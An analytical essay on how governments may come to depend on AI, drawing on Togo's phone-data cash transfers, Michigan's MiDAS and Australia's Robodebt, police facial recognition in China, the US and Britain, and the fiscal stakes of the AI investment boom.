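In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to people who had lost their income, but it had no register of who was poor, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In April it launched a programme called Novissi, which used the voter roll to find informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. People applied for and received the money by phone.

The government worked with researchers to extend the programme to poor rural areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes and evaluates their method. They first used other researchers' wealth estimates, derived from satellite images, to pick the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to their phone records, and trained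 a model to predict poverty from phone use alone. The model scored every subscriber in those cantons, and the programme paid the people it ranked as poorest.

The budget covered 29% of people in the chosen areas, so the researchers asked how many of the poorest 29% each possible method would have missed.

| Way of choosing recipients | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
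| Poorest occupations first | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
| Lottery | 70% |
| Informal occupations, as in Lomé | 78% |

The model was the best method available and still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. These figures rely on a rough measure of poverty, since the survey estimated it from household characteristics and did not measure what people consumed. People without access to a phone could not get the money. In a simulated national programme, the phone method missed 50% of the poorest, while methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have, would have missed between 37% and 46%.

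If the model had failed in the autumn of 2020, the government could have fallen back on targeting the poorest prefectures, which would have missed 61% of the poorest people instead of 53%. That would have been a real loss for the families concerned, but only a modest increase in errors for a government that had to stop using the model. When the model or its phone data was about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10–14%, which nearly eliminated its advantage over choosing by area. Restoring it took a new survey of phone users, which does not involve frontier AI.

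The rural payments ran from November 2020 to August 2021, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. In a randomised trial, Aiken (2023) found from surveys that the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health. Phone data could not detect the improvement, so a government that relied on that data alone would have concluded that its programme had no effect.

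Novissi continued, reaching more than 142,000 people in 2024–25. In December 2025 Togo started a larger scheme for 700,000 households. Dossavi reports in *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* that the national statistics institute and a state development agency identified the households using poverty indicators. The money still arrives by phone, according to Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025). Togo appears to have kept the payment system but now has its own institutions choose the recipients.

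### Michigan and Australia stop their systems

Michigan and Australia automated their efforts to recover money from people they thought they had overpaid. Neither was facing a surge of claims at the time, so these cases offer little evidence about what governments adopt in a crisis. They are much more useful for understanding how governments come to give up a system.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and could record fraud if the claimant didn't reply. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. For nearly two years, MiDAS made many of these findings without staff review. When the state reviewed 22,427 of them, it found 93% were wrong. The usual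 estimate is that about 40,000 people were falsely accused.

Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency ended the fully automated fraud findings later that year. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million. The agency put staff back in charge of fraud decisions but was still using MiDAS to handle ordinary claims when the pandemic began. It was fairly easy for Michigan to stop the automated accusations, but stopping payments would have been much harder.

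Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Robodebt would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those without work, and the agency would demand the benefits back.

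The scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and ran until November 2019. According to the judge who approved the later class-action settlement, the government raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people. In 2017 the national ombudsman described the scheme's faults, a Senate committee recommended suspending it, and a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. But the government continued the scheme until a claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in the Federal Court, where the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis.

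The royal commission that condemned Robodebt reported in 2023, more than three years after the scheme ended. Most of the cost also came late: refunds of more than A$700 million, compensation of A$112 million and a further A$475 million under a 2025 agreement. So litigation ended the harmful practice in both countries, while inquiries and payouts mainly settled who was to blame and what they owed.

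Both governments could comply without interrupting anyone's income. When Robodebt stopped, the treasury lost revenue it had counted on, and several hundred thousand people stopped getting debt letters. It would be harder for a court to order an agency to switch off the system that pays its claimants, and the court might well give the agency a year to comply.

### What benefits agencies use now

In 2025 the British Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to read about 25,000 incoming letters a day and pick out people who might need urgent help. It was also using machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, though officials made the final decision. The department's own analysis had found that the system flagged people unevenly by age, disability and nationality. The department had also abandoned several other AI prototypes,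 including one meant to speed up disability payments.

American agencies use AI for similar work. The Washington Employment Security Department planned a Google virtual agent that would answer common questions and some queries about individual claims, and let callers book a call back from a person. Nevada signed a contract with Google in 2024 for software that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals for a human referee to check. Officials hoped to reduce several hours of writing to a few minutes. If a referee used the time saved to hear more appeals, they would soon find it hard to go back to writing rulings without the software.

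In all these cases an official is supposed to make the decision, but it is doubtful how much that protects anyone. In *Austerity Intelligence*, De Liban (2025) draws on 12 years as a legal aid lawyer to describe clients who wrongly lost health cover, unemployment benefits and Social Security because of automated systems. Disabled clients lost hours of home care when an algorithm contradicted the state's own nurse. De Liban sees no case in which AI has improved access to benefits on a scale to match the harm, though Novissi is a partial, temporary counterexample. An agency can still depend on a system that harms claimants, and its dependence may make it slower to admit the system's faults.

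The clearest staff cuts are at the US Social Security Administration, which announced in February 2025 that it would reduce its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also expanded an AI agent on its national phone line, which its commissioner credited with handling a large share of calls. That summer, though, it moved about 1,000 people from local offices to answer phones, so it still had people who could do the work, but had to take them from other tasks. Cutting 7,000 staff reduces the agency's capacity to work without AI. Whether it loses that capacity entirely depends on how many of the remaining employees can decide a claim without the software, a number that agencies do not routinely publish.

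*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) explains how governments that cut human capacity in favour of automation could lose the expertise they would need to take the work back. It calls this "failure by success", because early gains encourage further use and hide the loss.

In a survey experiment in Britain, people read short descriptions of human or AI-assisted services in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed problems such as reliance that would be hard to reverse. Voters may therefore support keeping a fallback if somebody tells them it is disappearing, though it is unclear whether they would pay for one. The experiment did not measure dependence inside agencies or survey people who were waiting for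 a payment.

### The adoption gap

The worry so far has been that governments will adopt too much AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) worries that the US government will adopt it too slowly and then too fast. Vaintrob expects old IT systems, difficult procurement, too few technical staff and risk-averse officials to hold agencies back while companies race ahead. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the totals suggest.

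When something goes wrong, or an administration changes its priorities, agencies have to automate in a hurry, with little time for testing and few people who understand what they are buying. There may also be fewer suppliers by then, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. Vaintrob concludes that adopting AI gradually now is safer than rushing later, and that it would help the government oversee AI companies.

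The events of 2020 support part of this. When claims surged, California's system needed staff to process most of them, and the state then added automation and suspended some rules. Massachusetts had moved its system to the cloud in 2017 and told GAO that the system handled the extra regular claims without crashing. States with modernised systems also launched two of the three new federal programmes sooner, by 8 and 15 days on average. But claimants in Massachusetts still waited up to three hours on the phone, and faster launches are not evidence about safety.

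Critics object that a government that relies on AI would hurt itself by restricting it, so faster adoption could make regulation less likely. They also suspect that officials lack willingness more than competence. A government may understand the dangers of a model and still refuse to act, and using more AI would do little to make it more willing. Some add that government purchases would give AI companies more money to develop new models, though private customers and investors already provide far more.

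Vaintrob accepts some of this criticism and warns that increasing reliance on AI may weaken oversight of the companies that supply it. The best reply to the critics is that avoiding AI does not keep a government independent for long. A government that has no experts of its own and buys in a panic from the only supplier that can deliver will be in a worse position than one that has spent five years learning what the software can do.

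Which side is right depends largely on whether agencies keep their staff. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and people qualified to step in when automation fails. An agency that adopted AI early and kept those people would be better prepared for a crisis and freer to switch the AI off. But agencies often buy automation to employ fewer people. Illinois put its chatbot's savings at about $100 million a year, and an agency that kept thousands of agents in reserve would not see such savings. For work that agencies cannot postpone, the critics' prediction seems more likely unless there is a firm commitment to pay for the reserve.

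### Which tasks create dependence

An agency's exit cost depends mainly on whether people go without money when the software stops, and on how much skill the replacement needs.

| Task | If the AI stopped | Likely dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions | Longer queues; the answers are still on the website | Low |
| Choosing recipients of emergency aid | Simpler rules, with more errors | Low to moderate |
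| Finding past overpayments | The government recovers less money | Low for claimants, higher for the budget |
| Reading and sorting letters | Urgent cases wait until staff find them | Moderate |
| Drafting appeal rulings | Appeals take longer | Moderate, rising with the caseload |
| Checking identity and deciding routine claims | Payments slow down or stop | High once experienced staff have gone |

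These ratings are judgements, and staffing could change any of them. For instance, a system that decides claims matters less if every office keeps enough people to handle the most urgent claims.

Routine claims are the most likely source of dependence because agencies must process many of them on short deadlines. Agencies also have the most reason to automate these claims, since they are much alike. But checking a payslip against a wage record does not require the most capable model. An agency that depended on AI for this work could probably go years without noticing a freeze on training new models, though a general shutdown of AI systems would disrupt it badly.

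The hardest skill to recover would be settling awkward cases. Between April 2020 and early 2021, Georgia rehired 47 retired employees, most of them in the first three months of the pandemic, because they already knew how to process claims. Together with a few colleagues who had returned earlier, they had worked about 72,600 hours by the middle of 2021. An agency that had left awkward cases to software for twenty years would have very few retirees with the experience to help.

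## Unrest and the use of AI by police

Government purchases are easier to trace after unrest than after a wave of layoffs, because protests and police contracts both have dates and places. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) traced purchases of facial recognition software in China after unrest. This software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists among the faces it has on file. The paper comes closest to directly measuring the first premise, that crises push governments to use more AI.

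### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The four economists took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events reported in news around the world. The episodes were protests, public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. The economists then searched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from the country's 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They found about 28,000 purchases by police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

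They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + the prefecture's usual level + the national level that quarter + other local factors

The other local factors included economic output, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. One standard deviation was roughly 18 episodes for unrest and 3.5 contracts for purchases, so the police signed about one extra contract for every 27 episodes. Police in the average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell.

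Timing alone cannot rule out a common cause. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for police software. The economists therefore used the weather to test for this. A thunderstorm may keep a crowd at home, but it has no obvious effect on what software the police order three months later. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather made more likely, the unrest is probably the cause.

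A statistical procedure started with 18 weather measures and picked the combinations that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China. With this method, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, or one contract for every 14 or 15 episodes of unrest.

The higher figure needs some caution because the procedure splits the data at random. When the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24. Weather alone also did not strongly predict local unrest, so the method relies on combining it with unrest elsewhere. But both methods find an effect in the same direction, and 0.20 to 0.25 seems a reasonable estimate. Counting contracts also does not account for their size, so an order covering 30 million people counts the same as a small one.

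The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people and assigning a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. As in the benefits agencies, this may be how dependence starts. A force that hires fewer people also needs fewer citizens willing to serve in it. Beraja and colleagues did not study what happened when a system stopped working, so their data can't show whether the remaining officers would have coped.

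### Later protests and the suppliers' gains

It is harder to find out whether the software reduced protests. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem that facial recognition caused unrest. The economists therefore tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect in places that already owned more of the technology.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect on unrest of weather that favours protest by about a quarter, and AI together with cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies. In the simplest version of the test, the result for AI alone is weak, significant only at the 10% level, but controlling for population strengthens it. Martin Beraja said in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023)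 that the technology seemed "effective in chilling unrest".

The suppliers also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A police contract raised output more than a civilian agency's contract did in the same kind of place, which suggests that the police offered something besides money and connections. This was most likely police data, because developers can use it to train software for other customers. Firms with these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where very few firms export.

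Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the state to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and better AI makes the state more secure. If so, a government in this position has a reason to want its AI industry to prosper. This seems to give some support to the third premise, that dependence extends to continued development.

But it is a small step. The economists acknowledge that the new products were mostly minor inventions, and they could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They also do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. The purchases they studied ended in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and were all of one narrow technology in one autocracy.

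Above all, the paper measures government purchases, and a government can buy a technology eagerly while regulating it strictly, as China has. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, and to update the filing when the system changes. Companies that offer generative AI must also verify users' identities and control content. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes these rules and notes that major updates can trigger security reviews. The rules serve censorship more than safety, but they can delay or limit the release of an AI system, and China imposed them after years of using AI to keep order.

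### False alarms and frightened citizens

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can give an autocrat the control that its sellers promise. Their first argument is that real threats are so rare that most alerts would be false. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and is right 99% of the time about both the threats and the innocent. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one alert in a thousand is correct. Police who pursue every alert will waste their time and make enemies, but raising the threshold for an alert means missing more of the real threats.

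Fear of surveillance makes the data less reliable. People who know that software is monitoring them use coded language, leave their phones at home or pretend to be loyal, and the system then learns from this behaviour. Local officials also distort the data. They may hide unrest when the central government wants calm and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. A ruler can end up with precise figures that misrepresent public opinion and the level of unrest.

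In 2022, during a banking scandal in China's Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Such abuses added to the anger behind the nationwide protests that November, and the government soon dropped most of its pandemic restrictions. In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to catch women without a headscarf. The cameras did not prevent a huge uprising in January 2026, which the regime put down with live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

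The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. *AI-tocracy* mostly concerns small local episodes in ordinary times, while the Chinese and Iranian examples involve mass protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI works well for finding a person whose picture the police already have, but they criticize attempts to predict which unknown citizens will cause trouble.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in claiming that better AI cannot solve the problem of false positives. A system that was right about 99.99% of innocent people would flag only about 100 of them in the same million, and a police force could check that many by hand. If such accuracy were possible, a nervous regime would have a strong reason to want better models. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that dissidents keep changing their behaviour and that the data stays corrupt, which probably does limit accuracy. But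 a regime that believes the next model will find its enemies has a reason to refuse to restrain AI development, even if that belief is wrong.

Iran also shows that a government may have a fallback that most welfare agencies lack. When its cameras failed to keep order, the government could still turn to soldiers, an appalling alternative. An autocracy with a loyal army may therefore use surveillance software every day without depending on it for survival.

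### American bans after 2020

Between 2019 and 2021 about two dozen American states and localities restricted facial recognition. Studies had found that it was worse at identifying Black people, and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 strengthened the case for restrictions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Boston passed its ban in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, passed one that September after months of nightly protests. Minneapolis followed in February 2021, less than a year after riots over the police killing of George Floyd.

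In these cities, a crisis of public order led to less police technology because many residents blamed the police for it and their councils responded. The first premise seems to hold only in a crisis where the public wants the state to do more.

New Orleans and California both eased limits on police use of facial recognition during a crisis over crime. Homicides in New Orleans were 67% higher over two years than in the two years before, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the city's ban. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let officers request facial recognition for violent crimes, as Police Magazine (2022) reported. In California, police opposed making the state's temporary ban on facial recognition in body cameras permanent, while news reports of shop robberies were alarming legislators. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports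 that the effort to make the ban permanent failed, so it lapsed at the end of the year.

| Place | Change | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Ban on local police use in 2021, replaced by rules in July 2022 | Live scanning still illegal in June 2025 |
| New Orleans | Ban in 2020, loosened in July 2022 | No council approval for live scanning |
| California | Body-camera ban from 2019 | Expired at the end of 2022 |
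| Vermont | Near-total ban, with an exception for child sex crimes from 2021 | Near-total ban still in force in May 2022 |
| Boston, San Francisco, Portland, Minneapolis | Bans passed between 2019 and 2021 | Campaigners still cite all four as bans in 2026 |

The last row comes from Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the site of a campaign for New York to follow these cities, which has little reason to dwell on exceptions. Virginia's current position comes from Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*, which also lists Massachusetts as forbidding live scanning.

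Better accuracy and heavier lobbying contributed to the reversals, as did crime. Federal tests had found large improvements in accuracy, although another federal agency reported in 2022 that major tools still failed more often to match African Americans. Companies had little say in the process that produced Virginia's ban, but a year later their lobbyists were prepared. Virginia's new law requires at least 98% accuracy in a federal test and bars police from treating a match as sufficient grounds for a warrant. Some of the push for reversal looks more like ordinary industry influence than a response to an emergency.

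Dependence on AI explains the reversals even less. Police who ask to end a ban have been working without the banned tool, at least officially. (Officers in New Orleans had used facial recognition for years while the city did not allow it.) The reversals show that a government under pressure may drop a limit on its own use of AI, but not that it had become unable to manage without AI. None of these laws restricted what companies could develop.

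### New Orleans after the attack on Bourbon Street

New Orleans later faced a much more sudden crisis and did not loosen its rules again. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into crowds on Bourbon Street, killing 14 people, and in May ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. The police said they used facial recognition on the day of the escape to identify one of the inmates.

The city already had live facial recognition through Project NOLA, a private non-profit that receives video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, shops and churches. About 200 of these cameras can search passing faces for wanted people. From 2022, Project NOLA sent alerts directly to officers. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after a newspaper investigation raised doubts about their legality,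 and then asked the council to relax the law.

Two council members proposed an ordinance to do so. After several postponements, one of them withdrew it in August, saying it needed more study. It had not passed despite a terrorist attack and a jailbreak in the same year. But Project NOLA continued to send matches to the state police and federal agencies, so the pause reduced the city's own use of live scanning but did not end the practice there.

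In 2026 New Orleans also had a budget crisis. The federal Model Cities programme was offering local governments $300 million for police technology, on condition that they help with deportations. The city considered applying but announced on 31 August that it would not (Ludwig, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*, 2026). That month, its council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, while the police prepared to use more of them (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026).

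San Diego's council went further in November and got rid of surveillance cameras, according to *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026). Local limits may matter less if the federal government supplies the technology itself. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Homeland Security plan to give local police the software that immigration agents use.

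### Britain after the 2024 riots

In late July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, and false rumours about the killer set off riots across England. On 1 August Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised "wider deployment of facial recognition technology" to deal with rioters who moved from town to town (*Prime Minister Keir Starmer's statement in Downing Street*, 2024). The government also announced a national programme against violent disorder. A police leader quoted in *Prime Minister launches new clamp down on criminal and violent disorder* looked forward to "further work on tools such as Live Facial Recognition".

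Before the riots, South Wales Police had tried live facial recognition in 2017, and London's Metropolitan Police had used it operationally since 2020. Expansion continued long after the riots ended. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new camera vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it planned to raise the number to 50. The riots gave ministers a reason to expand a practice already under way, and it is hard to know how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

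By the end of 2026 the government was expanding police use of facial recognition and writing rules for it. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office said the technology helped catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year, and promised safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future police technology. The rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the official who oversees police biometrics supported the rules but wanted Parliament to specify the safeguards.

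In the same week, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live scanning at transport hubs and public events to enforce immigration law, which has little to do with the disorder of 2024. Once a state owns the vans and has trained the officers, it can add new uses at little cost, so it can gain more reasons to keep a system after the original crisis has passed. This makes the system harder to give up, even if police could still do each task without it.

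### Whether police need frontier AI

None of this gives a government much of a stake in frontier AI. A facial recognition system is a small program that only compares faces. A cap on training the largest general-purpose models would not affect the vans in England or the cameras on Bourbon Street. Police could also keep updating their software with new faces, since that takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

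General-purpose models would connect police work more closely to the question of restraining AI development, and police have begun to use them. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, has sold a product called Draft One since 2024. It transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses an OpenAI model to draft the police report, which the officer must check. A California law now requires police to keep the first draft of any report written with AI and to disclose that AI was used. If the software stopped working, officers could go back to writing the reports themselves, unless the force had cut staff in the meantime.

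AI may be better suited to intelligence work, because agencies have far more text than their staff can read. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code for a surveillance tool. According to the users' sales material, the tool searched social media for protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese security services. It appeared to run on other companies' models, including one from Meta that anyone can download. American suppliers evidently expect similar demand at home, since mass surveillance of Americans was one of two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon.

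A security service that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it from sale. The service would want a newer model if its targets learned to evade the old one, or if it believed a more accurate one would solve the problem of false alarms. A government does not need either improvement in the way it needs to pay claimants, but security services are good at persuading ministers that they must not fall behind.

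Ministers can also protect police use of AI without opposing restraint on its development. When the European Union negotiated its AI Act, governments that wanted live facial recognition obtained exceptions for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks and finding missing people. They also kept national security outside the law. The Act still imposes binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models.

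## Public debt, tax revenue and growth from AI

A finance ministry that doesn't use AI can still depend on it, if spending on data centres keeps builders in work and rising share prices bring in tax. This dependence is tied more closely to frontier AI than the use of AI in benefits offices or police stations is, because investors are paying for future models.

### Why governments avoid frightening investors

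Governments need private investment for jobs and revenue, so they avoid policies that would deter it, even when no company lobbies them. Political scientists call this structural dependence, and Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of it in *The Market as Prison* (1982). A government cannot order businesses to invest. If it raises their taxes or tightens pollution rules, some will invest less, people will lose their jobs, and voters will blame the government. Nobody has to plan or want this outcome for officials to learn to expect it and drop the policy early.

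This makes structural dependence awkward to study, because a government that never seriously considers a restriction leaves no record of having rejected one.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein modeled the theory mathematically in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found that it was overstated. A government can tax the profits that shareholders take out and spend, and exempt the profits they reinvest. If the tax is 50%, investing a dollar costs a shareholder only 50 cents of spending today, and the tax also halves what the shareholder can spend from the returns later. The rate of return is unchanged, so the tax gives shareholders no reason to invest less.

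If shareholders expect the tax to take effect next year, they will take their profits out this year, and investment will fall in the meantime. In the model, a government can cope with almost any division of income once its policy is in place, but it may lose a lot by announcing the policy beforehand.

A government could use such a tax to take a larger share of AI profits without slowing the industry. A training freeze would slow the industry however it was designed, because it forbids the investment itself. A long public debate about a freeze might also drive investors away before any law existed, which gives a government worried about losing them a reason not to start the debate.

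Lindblom's argument fits AI less well when it comes to jobs. A large data centre employs few people once it is built, and the models it runs may replace workers elsewhere. Voters who fear for their jobs may not punish a government for slowing AI down, and some would reward it.

### What the boom adds to the economy

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, openly argued that slowing AI would harm the economy. In November 2025 he said that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, adding "We can't afford to go backwards", but denied that this was a case for bailing out AI companies (Asianet Newsable). *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that he later told technology executives and lawmakers, while still adviser, that slowing AI was a bad idea because of "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". It also quotes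 what he wrote in May, after leaving the post: "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

As evidence, Sacks said that AI had supplied 75% of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. Bove reaches a similar figure by adding up spending on computers, software and research, which contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. But plenty of software and research is unrelated to AI, and the sum does not subtract imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import, so American GDP does not change.

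Imports greatly reduce the amount that AI investment adds to GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much smaller the economy would have been without the boom. He found that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and he assumed that three-quarters of this went on imports. On that assumption, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

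Rising share prices mattered about as much, because people spend more when their shares gain value. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. With this spending included, the AI boom had raised GDP by about 0.6%, roughly $200 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

If the boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession". The effect is so mild partly because the boom has raised interest rates and held back other investment, such as housing, which could recover if rates fell. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has dropped from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%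 since 2023–24.

Furman stresses that this is one model. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gives a higher estimate, with investment and share-price gains together adding more than a percentage point to growth, but notes that the share of imports is an open question. The loans behind the data centres may also be a danger. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns of debt arrangements that "mask real risk", and a bad shock to lenders could spread in ways that a model based on ordinary decades would not capture.

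The stake is likely to grow. According to the same Brookings paper, the buildout will need up to 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, up from about 2.5% in late 2026. Even so, on the available figures, Sacks's claim that stopping AI would halt the economy is far from true. But structural dependence influences governments through what officials expect, so a government that believed the claim would still act on it.

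### California's reliance on technology shares

California has a more direct stake in growth from AI than the federal government does. Its largest source of revenue is a steeply progressive income tax, and the top 1% of earners pay about half of it in good years. Many of them work for technology companies that pay partly in shares. When those shares rise, the state collects more tax on that pay and on any gains when people sell.

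In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget, linked strong income tax receipts to enthusiasm about AI. It still projected a deficit of almost $18 billion for the following year, and warned that the gains in share prices might not last. After the dot-com crash, the state's income tax receipts fell by about a quarter in a single year. California must pass a balanced budget, so it cannot cover a shortfall by borrowing as the federal government can.

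California's record on regulating AI is mixed, although it would be the last state to regulate if structural dependence simply determined policy. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, including the ability to shut a model down. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, the law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The state accepted the measure less likely to disturb investors and rejected the stricter one, as Lindblom would expect, but ordinary lobbying and honest doubts about SB 1047 would also explain this.

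### Taxing profits when wages shrink

Corporate taxes made up only about 6% of federal revenue in roughly the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, while individual income taxes made up 52%, according to *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026). If AI companies and their suppliers made a combined $500 billion in taxable profit, the 21% corporate rate would bring in $105 billion. That is about 0.3% of GDP, compared with a deficit of around 6% of GDP.

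AI companies may for now pay less tax than one would expect from their profits. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Heavy spending on chips therefore reduces a company's current tax bill, and a freeze on AI development that ended those purchases could raise corporate tax receipts for a year or two. The treasury would lose more revenue from falling share prices than from corporate tax.

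AI could also shrink the most important tax base, which is wages. Suppose, for illustration, that wages are taxed at 30% and profits at 20%. If companies stop paying $100 billion in wages and make $100 billion in extra profit, national income stays the same but tax revenue falls by $10 billion. Profits would have to rise by $150 billion to make up for the lost tax on wages, before the government paid anything to the people who had lost their jobs.

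A finance ministry looking at these figures might welcome slower AI progress, or at least enough time to rewrite the tax code. People who treat AI revenue purely as a reason to leave the industry alone tend to overlook that the treasury's own interests can also favor restraint.

### Growing out of the debt

America's gross national debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "we can grow our way out of that" (Fortune, 2026), but did not mention AI in that remark. Elon Musk, who no longer held a government post, suggested that productivity gains from AI might be the only way to save the country from its debt (Pringle, 2026).

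The administration's forecasts suggest that it shares some of this hope. It assumes long-run growth of 3% a year, while others assume about 2%, and AI seems to be a significant part of the reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). The administration projects that this faster growth, together with tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit over ten years. *AI won't fix America's debt, Guardian analysis argues* (Popa, 2026) covers a newspaper analysis which concluded that the White House was counting on growth from AI, and that budget experts thought the numbers fell well short.

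The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's own forecaster, expects far less. It forecasts that wider use of generative AI will raise productivity growth by only 0.1 percentage point, as AEI notes. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) reports that CBO projects debt held by the public to rise from 100% of GDP to 120% by 2036, even with the boost from AI. This measure excludes what the government owes itself, so it is about $32 trillion rather than $40 trillion.

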